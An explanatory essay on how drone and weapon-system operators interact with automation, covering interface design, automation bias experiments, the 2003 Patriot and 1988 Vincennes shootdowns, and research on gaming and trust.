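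This lag seems to matter more than the order of the equation. In *Characteristics That Make Linear Time-Invariant Dynamic Systems Difficult for Humans to Control*, Seyyed Mousavi, Zhang and colleagues asked 55 people to turn a joystick to keep an on-screen object lined up with a moving one. Each person did this 40 times over a week, and each of five groups used a system that responded differently. People did about as well with one third-order system as with a second-order system, because the extra order had not added lag. They did worst with the two systems that lagged most. Practice helped every group, cutting the average error by at least 42 per cent. The finding is partly discouraging for remote operators, because radio and video links add delays that familiarity with the handset will not remove.

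### A drone flown from a phone

*Collaborative Exploration with a Micro Aerial Vehicle* (Pitman and Cummings, 2012) describes a phone interface that feels like rate control to the user while software flies the drone by position. David Pitman and Mary Cummings, then at MIT, designed it for people who have something else to do while they fly, such as soldiers searching for a suspect.

The phone interface has two modes. In one, the operator taps points on a map and the drone flies to them in order. In the other, called nudge control, she holds down a dead man switch on the screen and tilts the phone in the direction she wants the drone to go. A steeper tilt gives a larger command. She swipes around a circle to turn the drone and pinches or spreads her fingers to change its height.

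Nudge control feels as if the tilt sets the drone's speed. A patent on the technique, *System and method for providing perceived first-order control of an unmanned vehicle*, sets out what happens instead:

1. The software converts the tilt into a short distance from the drone's current location.
2. It scales that distance down so that each change stays small.
3. It can then check the new location against forbidden areas and known obstacles, and cut the command back if necessary.
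4. It sends the resulting coordinates to the drone, whose autopilot flies there.

In simplified form, each new target is *x*(target) = *x*(now) + *gu*, where *g* is the scaling factor, and the software keeps the target inside the permitted area. While the operator tilts the phone, the software keeps setting new targets slightly ahead of the drone, which follows them smoothly. As she tilts further, a dot on the screen moves towards an outer circle, which adds to the impression of speed. But each command specifies a position, so if one arrives late, the drone may pause but won't overshoot that position, as it could under rate or acceleration control.

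The operator therefore feels that she is teleoperating the aircraft, but she is doing something closer to supervisory control. She sets a series of tiny goals, and the autopilot does the flying. This works well for its purpose and isn't deceptive in a harmful sense, but it makes her sense of being in command poor evidence of how much she controls.

*Collaborative Micro Aerial Vehicle exploration of outdoor environments* (Pitman, 2010) reports a usability study of an iPhone interface. After watching a demonstration and training for three minutes, fourteen people used it to fly a real drone on search and identification tasks. Thirteen met their objectives without a crash or collision. People who were more patient, and those who had scored higher on a spatial orientation test, tended to control the drone more precisely.

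Staff at Boeing in Seattle also used the design to fly a small rotorcraft around an athletic field at MIT, some 2,500 miles away. MIT News' *Using a phone to fly a drone* contrasted the few minutes of instruction this took with the months of training soldiers needed for existing drones. The comparison is a little unfair, because the soldiers' course presumably covered much more than making the aircraft move.

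A larger reservation about the 13 successes is that participants used a real drone to explore a simulated city, which Pitman called a "GPS-simulated urban environment". Solovey, Ryan and Cummings later explained in *CODA* that the early tests had no obstacles and used software boundaries to prevent crashes. Outdoors, the drone was tethered and flew in an open field with an invisible barrier around it. The study shows that after three minutes of training a beginner can get a drone to a place and look at things there, but it gives little evidence of how well the same beginner would do near a wall.

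### Flying near walls

Solovey and her coauthors tested that in a simulator. Each participant again had three minutes of practice, then seven minutes to fly down corridors, through a doorway and into a room, find two signs and read them aloud. This time the software did not prevent collisions. Everyone flew once with the original phone display and once with a new one, CODA, which marked the direction of nearby obstacles at three levels of urgency. The phone also vibrated at the most urgent level, one metre from an obstacle.

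On the original display, only 4 of the 35 people whose results the researchers analysed avoided crashing. With the warnings, 9 did. Twelve finished the task on both displays and nine on neither. People flew into walls even though most of them knew the device well, with 28 having rated their comfort with an iPhone at four or five out of five.

Comparing this result with Pitman's suggests that the safety of the original interface depended heavily on protection that its users could not see. The missing boundary should not be treated as the only cause of the difference, because the corridors were also narrow and the simulated video was jerky and delayed to imitate the outdoor system.

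With the new display, people said they were more aware of their distance from obstacles, and the average rating rose from 2.6 to 3.2 out of 5. They did not think they had become better at finding and reading the signs, and the number who finished the task did not increase. The display's help with steering did not extend to reading signs, which was the closest thing to a judgement task in the experiment, though far simpler than deciding whether a truck carries mortars.

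### What the operator no longer sees

During the earlier outdoor flights, people sometimes tilted the phone and the drone did not respond, or did something other than what they had asked, because the software was holding it back from the invisible barrier. Nothing on the screen explained this, and Solovey and colleagues report that the operators became frustrated. To an operator, a safety limit, a weak radio link and a gust of wind could all look alike.

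The limits can also be wrong. In an outdoor demonstration of CODA, the researchers used satellite positioning to mark no-fly zones around real obstacles. The drone's measured position drifted by two to four metres, and the zones drifted too. A zone could end up beside the obstacle it was supposed to cover, leaving the obstacle exposed and blocking a clear path. Neither of the two people who flew the course had a collision. But someone who had learned from a hundred safe flights that the drone "won't let you hit anything" would have had no reason to suspect that the zones had moved.

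Modes cause a different problem. A mode is a setting that changes how a machine responds to the same input or what it does on its own. Mode confusion happens when the operator believes the machine is in one mode but it is in another. Suppose the drone looking for the mortar loses its radio link for a moment and switches to flying home. The operator has just tilted her phone to the left, which is also the direction of home. She sees the drone turn and thinks it is responding to her command. She may not discover her mistake until she tries to turn right.

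A crash in North Dakota shows how much can depend on the state of the automation. On 6 August 2021, a Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, had been flying for 14 hours when the workstation on the ground locked up. According to Marchbank in *The unseen hand*, the aircraft had a program for returning to base by itself, but the pilot did not cut the link from the ground, so it arrived too high. It tried to abandon the landing, missed the runway and flew into the ground. Air Force investigators found that it would have descended and approached normally if the link had been cut. Marchbank doesn't report what the pilot believed at the time, so this may not have been mode confusion in the strict sense.

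Remote operators also lack physical warnings. Mitchell Bannink, an airline first officer and a university's chief drone pilot, told Marchbank that a drone operator can't hear the rush of wind that a pilot on board would notice in a dive. Alan Hobbs, a human factors researcher, added that remote pilots may not know they are in turbulence, heavy rain or hail, and can't smell smoke.

Good automation can also hide worsening conditions from the operator. If she were holding the drone in place by hand, she would notice a rising wind because she would have to push harder on the stick. When a position loop holds the drone in place, the picture on her phone stays steady while the motors work harder and the battery drains faster. The first sign of trouble may come when the motors reach full power and the drone begins to slide downwind.

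### The irony of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they regard people as unreliable, but they leave people to do whatever the designers could not automate and to watch the machine in case it fails. The person has to step in when conditions are abnormal and the task is hardest, with less practice than somebody who had been doing it all along.

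People find it hard to stay alert while watching a screen for a rare event. Bainbridge argues that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human help, may require the greatest investment in training, but armies that buy easy-to-use drones to save on training assume the opposite.

Researchers call the resulting weakness the out-of-the-loop problem. People who supervise automation are slow to notice that it has failed, or slow to take over once they notice. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris measured this in 1995 with a car navigation task, in which people chose routes with different amounts of help from an expert system. When the system failed, those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide on their own than those who had worked manually. Intermediate levels of automation slowed people less.

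Their explanation is particularly relevant to drones. The people using automation had perceived the information about as well as everyone else but understood it less well, having moved from working things out to watching. A drone operator could likewise see the truck, the wall and the two people beside it, but be slow to work out what they meant for the strike. The freed-attention hypothesis assumes she will use her spare attention to think about the scene, and this result is evidence that people do not always do so. However, choosing a route is very different from approving an attack, and the experiment measured delay rather than the share of wrong proposals that people caught.

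Hobbs described a similar danger for remote pilots, who may be startled when a monotonous flight turns into an emergency without warning. He suggested that comfortable chairs and subdued lighting might not be the best choices for them.

One remedy is for the machine to request human control before it runs into a problem. In an experiment reported in *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Andersson and Othman, 2026), 33 people supervised a simulated ground vehicle while a drone scouted ahead of it. In one condition the vehicle sent them requests to take over, and in the other it made all the decisions. People felt more responsible when they received requests, but did not report a higher mental workload. They were also more likely to take manual control when the drone's information conflicted with the vehicle's sensors, and they did not take significantly longer to decide.

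These results are encouraging, but a machine can request a takeover only for problems it can detect. The Global Hawk operator had an obvious fault to deal with. A drone that labels irrigation pipes as mortar tubes with high confidence would not request a takeover, because it has detected no problem.

### Drones that fly the last stretch

Weapons now use this kind of automation at the end of an attack. The operator flies the drone towards a target and marks it on her screen. The software then follows that part of the picture from frame to frame and steers to keep it centred until the drone hits the target. This is called terminal guidance. It helps against jamming and the signal loss that often happens when a drone drops behind trees or buildings.

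Full autonomy remains rare in the war in Ukraine, according to *Human vs. Machine*, a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief. Most systems keep an operator in or on the loop and do not pick targets independently. They use autonomy for terminal guidance, navigating through jamming or avoiding collisions. The article contrasts them with Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception.

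Under the Pentagon's directive, a drone that only pursues the truck its operator has marked would be semi-autonomous, because she selected the target. That classification describes her role when she marks the truck. Her options afterwards depend on the radio link, as the table shows for a design with a cancel command.

| State of the link | What the operator sees | Whether she can stop the attack |
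|---|---|---|
| Video and commands both work | Live picture with a box around the target | Yes, until the delays use up the remaining time |
| Video lost, commands still work | A frozen or blank screen | Yes, but without knowing what has changed |
| Both lost | A frozen or blank screen | No; the drone continues or breaks off, depending on how its designers set it up |

Terminal guidance, in the last row, is most valuable when the link fails, but the operator can then no longer call off the attack. A designer could make the drone break off whenever it lost contact, which would preserve her veto but give up much of the military benefit.

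Even with a working link, the operator loses the ability to intervene shortly before the drone reaches the truck. Suppose the drone is 400 metres away when she marks the truck and flies at 20 metres per second, which gives her 20 seconds. In the outdoor demonstration by Solovey and colleagues, commands took between 0.25 and 0.75 seconds to get through, and video took between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. With the same delays, the drone would cover between 15 and 45 metres while the picture reached her and her command travelled back, not counting her reaction time. Current military links may well be quicker. But with any delay, there is some distance from the truck within which she could not respond if the motorcycle appeared, and an interface could show her when the drone is about to reach that distance.

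Terminal guidance could make her a better judge for the rest of those 20 seconds, because she doesn't have to hold the crosshair steady and can look at the road, the wall and the truck bed. Or she may feel that her part ended when she marked the target and turn to the next drone. She also has a new error to catch, because if a similar truck passes in front of the first one, the tracking software may follow the wrong vehicle while still showing a neat box and the word "locked". If she were steering by hand, she would have had to move the crosshair onto the second truck herself.

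### Commands in ordinary language

Speech and typing take the same development further. An operator can use a sentence to set a goal for a whole group of machines without learning any new skill, whereas stick controls set a position, speed or acceleration for one machine.

Suppose an operator with four drones says, "Search the road east of the village and stay away from the farm." The software has to determine which of two roads she means, how far along it to go, how close to the farm is too close, and which drone covers which part. If she had drawn a search area on a tablet, she would have made several of those choices herself. When all four drones set off in roughly the right direction, she may assume that the software has interpreted her instruction correctly.

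Because language is so familiar, people can easily overlook how much a command leaves out. People who work together fill the gaps from shared knowledge. A sergeant would know that "the farm" includes the barn across the track where the family is sheltering, but the software might draw its boundary around the farmhouse alone. The software can make this mistake before any drone moves, and the error can then spread to every drone in the group.

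Soldiers already read orders back over the radio to guard against misunderstandings. A drone interface could similarly draw the road, the farm's boundary and each drone's route on the map before launch. Repeating the operator's words would be much less useful because it wouldn't show how the system had interpreted them.

Stop commands need even more care because "stop" could mean hover, come home, or keep searching without attacking. If a group of armed drones misinterprets the command, the result could be fatal, and an operator who shouts it has no time for a clarifying question. A separate physical control with one fixed meaning would be safer and would fit the Pentagon's existing requirement for clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

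### The case for letting software fly

None of this justifies making operators fly the drone themselves. Someone controlling a drone's acceleration over a delayed video link has little attention left to notice who is standing near the truck. Pitman and Cummings's interface relieves operators of a task that people do badly, and a crash would leave them with no view of the scene.

Human piloting skill no longer provides much of a safety margin either. DeGeurin reported in October 2026 that an autonomous drone had won a major race against three former human world champions (*An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*). A race course is far more predictable than a battlefield, but if software can outfly the best pilots there, an operator's main reason to intervene will increasingly be that the drone is doing the wrong thing, rather than that she could fly it better.

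Automation can also help in an emergency, the situation in which Bainbridge's argument is most worrying. Cameron Devries of Textron Systems, a drone manufacturer, told Marchbank that when an engine fails, the system can reduce the electrical load and turn for home at once. The operator sees the warning, knows that the first steps are under way and has time to think. Her knowledge of what the system is doing is the important part of this example. The Global Hawk also had an automatic procedure, but its success depended on an action that the pilot did not take.

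Armies also want drones that beginners can fly because experienced operators get killed, and their replacements cannot spend months learning to use an aircraft that is hard to fly. The Cipher Brief mentions a Ukrainian brigade that reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in one week.

The Pentagon has built this into its $1.1 billion Drone Dominance programme, a series of competitions to choose and buy drones in large numbers. At an earlier round, companies had two hours to train military operators before the combat tests began, according to Deltek's *Defense Wants To Dominate Drones But Faces A Thin Industrial Base*. More than a hundred service members took part. The search for pilots that Udinmwen reported is for the next round, and its principle is that a drone is not ready if only experts can fly it well. *Pentagon recruits drone pilots from across services for upcoming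 competition* (Terrill, 2026) describes plans for a standing registry of operators and a call for people who have already flown drones through a first-person view.

A successful flight after two hours of training mainly shows that the automation worked during that flight. Competition organisers could learn more by jamming the link on some flights, shifting the satellite-navigation position by a few metres on others, and moving the tracking box onto the wrong vehicle, then timing how long the new operators take to notice.

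## Why operators accept wrong advice from a machine

When the tablet wrongly labels a pickup truck a mortar carrier, the operator may approve the strike without looking into the truck bed, or she may look, see pipes instead of a mortar, and approve it anyway. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call the first error weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. The two need different remedies. A camera that automatically zoomed in on the truck might help an operator who never looks, but it would do little for one who sees the pipes and defers to the label.

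### From label to approval

The software offers a label, the operator checks it or doesn't, and then she accepts or rejects it. A simple model shows what can cut the check short. Let *p* be the chance, as she sees it, that the label is wrong, *q* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the harm she would prevent by catching it, and *C* the cost of checking. A check is worth making when

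*pqL > C*

Operators don't do this sum, but it shows how each pressure affects the decision to check. If the software has been right all week, *p* looks tiny. If the picture is grainy, *q* is small, because even a careful look may not separate tubes from pipes. A heavy workload raises *C*, since attention the operator gives the truck is taken from something else, such as a second drone. Time pressure raises *C* further. If checking takes eight seconds and the truck will reach the trees in six, she will lose the target if she checks.

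Familiar controls can make it easier for an operator to check the machine's advice, but also to accept it unchecked. A gamepad that lets her swing the camera round without thinking reduces the effort of checking, as the freed-attention hypothesis predicts. With one-tap approval, skipping the check takes even less effort. An easy-to-use interface can therefore still make her more likely to accept the advice, if accepting is the easiest thing it offers.

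Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which found more automation bias when a system recommends a specific action than when it only helps with analysis. In this respect, "strike this vehicle" is riskier than "long objects in truck bed". Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a later review that found automation bias in people with only one task, such as reading heart traces, so the bias can occur without a heavy workload, although a heavy workload makes it worse.

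### Eighty students and a faulty assistant

Simulator studies in the 1990s had already shown pilots following faulty automated advice. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment testing whether automation makes people miss things they would otherwise have noticed. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students flew a basic flight simulation. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges for readings in the red, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map.

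Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. It failed to announce six of the 100 events over eight trials and gave wrong instructions for six others. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate, so anyone who checked them could have avoided every error.

| Measure | With the aid | Without the aid |
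|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the six on which the aid was silent | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, out of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one student in the aided group followed none of the wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six. Yet the aided group did better overall, because the aid was right on the other 88 events and helped people respond to them. On these figures, the aid gained them about eleven correct responses and lost them about six. If people had behaved the same way with a worse aid, the benefit would have disappeared once the aid failed on roughly one event in five. This calculation counts all errors equally, but mistaken strikes on farmers would be more serious than many other errors.

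The students with the aid did not track the target significantly better than the others or find the experiment any easier. Automating part of their job did not leave them with noticeably more attention for the rest. This counts against a simple version of the freed-attention hypothesis, although the aid helped with monitoring and not with steering.

The students also underrated the aid, estimating that it had been right about 81 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent. So a belief that the aid was infallible does not explain why they followed its wrong instructions. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports Skitka's explanations, which include social loafing, the tendency to work less hard when someone else (here, a computer) shares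 the task, and a preference for saving mental effort.

Professional pilots made errors similar to those of students who took part for course credit and had little at stake. According to Aviation Today, nearly all the pilots in one simulator study shut down an engine after a false fire message, although researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire. Afterwards the pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Asking operators how they would treat a machine's advice may therefore reveal little about what they will do with it.

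Skitka's group then tested remedies on 144 more students. Adding a second crew member, putting the word "Verify" beside every instruction, and telling students that they *must* verify instructions all failed to reduce errors. Students taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions, on average 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

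### The trouble with a steady record

People tend to monitor automation worst when they have little reason to check it. Research reviewed by Parasuraman and Manzey found that people missed more automation failures when a system's reliability was constant than when it varied. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, summarises related findings that overtrust grows as systems become more reliable and is more common when people perform manual tasks while monitoring a machine.

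Better software can weaken human oversight. Suppose an update cuts labelling errors from one in ten labels to one in a hundred. If the operator used to catch 80 per cent of the errors and now catches 30 per cent, the number that get past her in 1,000 labels falls from 20 to 7. The whole system is safer, but she contributes much less to its safety. If the unit then moves to a valley where the software errs as often as it did before the update, 70 errors in every 1,000 labels will get past her until she adjusts.

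An operator may be slow to adjust her trust to a machine's accuracy. *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022) reports a U.S. Army test of 22 drone operators in a realistic simulator. The operators used a target-finding aid that was either 90 or 70 per cent accurate. The researchers expected this gap to produce clearly different levels of trust, but it did not. The most tired operators distinguished most sharply between the two versions. The sample was small, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that operators may not notice a gap of 20 percentage points.

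Trust ratings are an imperfect guide to how operators behave. In a simulator study by the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, aviators' reported trust was not enough to predict how they used automation. An experiment at West Point tested whether gaming and experience with AI affect such trust. A long series of approvals can also reduce operators' attention, even if their trust stays the same.

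### Silent failures and false alarms

Operators also respond to the kind of error a machine makes. In an experiment published in *Human Factors* in February 2026, 68 people monitored simulated drones with an aid that warned of collisions. The aid was either miss-prone, sometimes staying silent when there was a danger, or false-alarm-prone, sometimes giving a warning when there was none.

*Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors in a simulated drone collision* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) measured two forms of dependence. Compliance means acting on the aid's warnings, and reliance means taking its silence as a sign that all is well. People complied more with the aid that was prone to misses and relied more on the one prone to false alarms. This is sensible, because when an aid gives warnings only when the evidence is strong, its warnings deserve attention but its silence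 is not a good sign that all is well.

However, their trust ratings fell by similar amounts with both aids. Earlier studies had left open whether people respond differently to the two errors only because a false alarm is more noticeable than a missed danger. Jackson and colleagues made the errors equally noticeable, and the difference in behaviour remained. An army that only asked its operators how much they trusted the aid would not learn whether they were ignoring its warnings or failing to watch the sky themselves.

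Distrust of one machine can also spread to another that works reliably. In Jackson's (2026) thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, people monitored two drones at once. An unreliable drone reduced their trust in a perfectly reliable one, and they used the reliable one less. Operators who supervise machines of varying reliability may therefore reject good advice from one because another has been unreliable.

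### Telling good advice from bad, and leaning towards "accept"

A low catch rate can mean that an operator can't tell wrong advice from right, or that she can but gives the machine the benefit of the doubt. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, separates the two. Let *H* be the share of wrong advice that she rejects, which is her catch rate, and *F* the share of right advice that she rejects. The function *z* turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.80) is about 0.84. Then:

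*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]*

The first measure, *d′*, shows how well the operator tells wrong advice from right. At zero, she is as likely to reject right advice as wrong. The second, *c*, is positive when she leans towards accepting advice and negative when she leans towards rejecting it.

The table compares three invented operators, each of whom reviews 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong.

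| Operator | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 | 10 | 190 |
| Lenient | 0.50 | 0.045 | 1.70 | 0.85 | 25 | 43 |
| Checks half, accepts the rest unseen | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 0.77 | 30 | 95 |

The even-handed and lenient operators are almost equally good at telling wrong advice from right, but the lenient one needs stronger evidence before she rejects a recommendation. She makes 68 errors to the even-handed operator's 200, so she would score much higher on a test of the percentage of correct decisions. But she accepts 25 wrong recommendations instead of 10. The even-handed operator does less harm overall if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than about ten times as bad as rejecting a right one. That condition seems easy to meet for a strike on a parked truck. When a missile may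 be seconds from hitting a barracks, however, rejecting a correct warning could be as deadly as accepting a false one.

The third operator is as good as the even-handed one when she looks at the picture, but she looks only half the time. Her *d′* is lower and her *c* is higher, although her eyesight and training are the same. An evaluator can't tell from these two measures whether she misjudged the picture or never opened it, and would also need a record of what she looked at.

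Skitka's figures allow a similar rough estimate. The aided students rejected about 35 per cent of the wrong instructions and failed to respond correctly to about 6 per cent of the right ones. If those failures count as rejections, *d′* is about 1.2 and *c* is about 1, a marked lean towards accepting. The estimate is rough partly because each student saw six wrong instructions, so one more rejection would raise a student's *H* by 17 percentage points. The formulas also assume that the evidence for right and wrong advice varies by the same amount.

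These measures make the rival hypotheses easier to test. If familiar controls free operators to attend more to the scene, *d′* should rise. If the controls reduce scrutiny, *c* should rise, and if operators also begin to skip checks, *d′* should fall.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003, two days into the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks and classifies objects in the air and fires missiles at them. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

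The battery did check, by sending the aircraft an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, but got no reply. The British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault its crew did not know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second type of query that all coalition aircraft used. The software had already treated the lack of a reply as one reason to classify the object as a missile, so the check seemed to confirm that classification but was not independent of it.

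The crew could not easily check the system's classification because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could not see the wider air picture and had to reach their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and a Tornado coming in to land happened to fit them. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

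On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) notes that American Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the main fighting. Nine were enemy missiles and two were friendly aircraft.

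The displays used a plain symbol even when the classification was doubtful, and missiles were far rarer than friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights, and judged the displays, software and operating rules a poor match for those conditions. Even if the software had mistaken only one flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would have shown about ten false missiles along with the nine real ones, and a crew that believed every missile symbol would have been wrong about half the time.

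### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, then the Navy's most advanced radar and combat system. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) pair the case with Patriot. They write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing after take-off, but that the crew reported a descending military aircraft.

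The official inquiry supports a narrower version of this. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the sensor data were accurate and showed the aircraft climbing steadily. But Aegis was not designed to identify types of aircraft, so the crew had to judge that themselves. They chose the wrong label, rather than overruling a correct one from the system, and then overlooked accurate data that should have made them doubt it.

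The mistake began within minutes of take-off. A sailor picked up a military IFF code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. He had pointed the IFF equipment at the airport, which military aircraft also used, and he had to move the area it queried by hand to follow the airliner. The code may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Meanwhile the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and a hard turn at 30 knots made it heel over.

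In about the last minute, another sailor repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending, although the readout at his own station would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed this on without checking the readout in front of him. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who expect an attack misperceive information that doesn't fit. The captain fired about seven minutes after the ship's radar first detected the airliner.

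Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, adds a more mundane cause. Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy jet that really was descending, far away over the Gulf of Oman. When the captain asked about the old number, his crew gave him accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner.

In this case the correct information was on the displays but hard to find. The large screens the captain was watching could not show altitude in real time, so he depended on what people told him. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended that the Navy consider showing on those screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Senior officers disagreed about how much the error mattered. The chairman thought the altitude reports probably did not settle the decision, while the general in charge of US forces in the region thought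 the last one might have been pivotal.

A second American ship, the *Sides*, also tracked the airliner. Its commander judged that the plane was civilian but, according to Cox, did not say so because he assumed that the *Vincennes* had better information. By deferring to the other ship's superior system, he removed a check on the people who were misreading it.

Telling operators to trust their machines less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped the crew of the *Vincennes*, who needed to pay more attention to their readouts and less to one another.

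### Does "automation bias" blame the wrong people?

The term can make it sound as if a flaw in the operators' minds caused these deaths. Alberdi (2009) argues that words such as "over-reliance" may misdescribe what goes wrong and lead to ineffective remedies. Organisations then tend to respond with more training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes.

The Patriot cases strongly support this objection. Hawley found that operational tests had already shown that the system could misclassify aircraft, but that operator training had not covered this. Army investigators criticised that training for "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". The Army had also tended to put inexperienced people in key crew positions. The Army acknowledged in a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that 12 years of training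 focused on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air. Hawley warned against blaming the operators too much, since in one sense they had done what the Army taught them.

Kahn and colleagues make a similar point by comparing the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. The two systems could perform much the same functions automatically, but the Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default, while the Navy spread identification among several sailors and taught them that parts of the system could fail. An operator's readiness to accept the system's advice therefore depended partly on policy that senior officers had set well in advance.

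The concept of automation bias is still useful. Skitka's experiment compared students from the same pool on the same events, and those with the aid missed far more, so the aid explains the difference, not unusually careless people. In this sense, "automation bias" is an effect that a system has on its users, and designers can measure it before anyone deploys the system. The term becomes unfair when an investigator uses it as the whole explanation for an accident.

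Jovchevski and colleagues suggest that errors caused by an unreasonable workload may not count as automation bias. They apply this to reports that Israeli analysts sometimes spent only seconds on each target proposed by Lavender, a system used in Gaza. They argue that if the analysts had no realistic chance to verify a target, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias.

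Moving blame away from operators does not automatically place it on anyone else. Coco points out that many war crimes require a particular state of mind, which an operator who sincerely believed a machine's wrong identification may not have had. The programmer who set the criteria and the commander who chose the default mode may not have had it either. Coco therefore calls for legislative, organisational and technical measures against the bias.

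## Whether gaming, AI experience or ease of use makes operators more trusting

Armies that recruit gamers want their speed at the controls, but years of play may also affect how much an operator trusts software. Experience with AI or an interface that is pleasant to use might also affect this trust. Researchers have studied all three, mostly with students and members of the public, but they have measured trust in such different ways that their results are hard to combine.

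### Four vehicles and an imperfect scheduler

The main evidence on gaming comes from Andrew Clare's doctoral research at MIT. *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, 2013) describes an experiment in which 48 students and researchers each supervised four simulated vehicles, one of them armed, on two 20-minute missions. The vehicles searched an area for ten hidden targets, tracked those they found and destroyed hostile ones when the rules of engagement allowed it. Scheduling software assigned the vehicles their tasks. Operators used a mouse and keyboard to request a new plan or a search of a particular place, but they could not steer a vehicle or give it a task directly.

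The scheduler was good but not perfect, and an operator who trusted it completely would have missed chances to improve on its plans. In a comparison mission where the human always obeyed the software, the vehicles covered 56.2 per cent of the area. Clare's participants averaged 63.0 per cent and did better than the comparison mission in 80 of their 96 missions.

Before the missions, Clare tried to shift people's trust with a technique psychologists call priming. One group read six comments from earlier users who liked the scheduler, a second read six complaints, and a third read nothing. The Psychologist's *In search of the optimum level of trust between human and machine* (2015) quotes one favourable comment, "The system is easy to use and intuitive to work with", and one complaint, "I did not always understand decisions made by the automated scheduler."

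People who had read a few positive comments began with trust ratings about 21 per cent higher than those who had read complaints, and 14 per cent higher than those who had read nothing. The complaints did not significantly lower trust compared with reading nothing. By the end of the experiment, after 40 minutes of using the scheduler, the three groups trusted it about equally. They also covered about the same share of the area.

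### Less trust, but more wrongly destroyed targets

The groups did differ in one serious kind of error. In 14 missions, the operator destroyed a target that was friendly or that the rules did not yet permit them to attack. Eleven of those missions were in the group that had read complaints. If lower trust generally improved judgement, that group should have made the fewest such errors.

Clare thought the most likely explanation was that these operators had less attention to spare. They took 61 per cent longer to answer a message in the fifth minute than the group that had read praise, and 46 per cent longer in the eleventh. They may have missed the instruction to hold fire, which also arrived as a message. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because three other measures of spare attention showed no difference. Each person also flew two missions, so the 11 bad missions could have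 come from as few as six people.

Still, the result is a reason not to treat distrust as a safeguard. The scheduler planned routes and assigned tasks, while the operator had to know which targets were hostile and whether she was allowed to attack them. Doubting the routes did not protect her from a mistake about the targets, and may have used up attention she needed to avoid one.

### The eighteen gamers

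Clare then compared the 18 participants who played computer or video games at least once a week with the other 30. The frequent players trusted the scheduler more at first, but their trust fell to the others' level during the mission. Across all 48 participants, how often someone played correlated only weakly with how much they trusted the scheduler (0.22, where 1 is a perfect correlation). It correlated more strongly with speed, and frequent players spent noticeably less of the mission busy with the interface.

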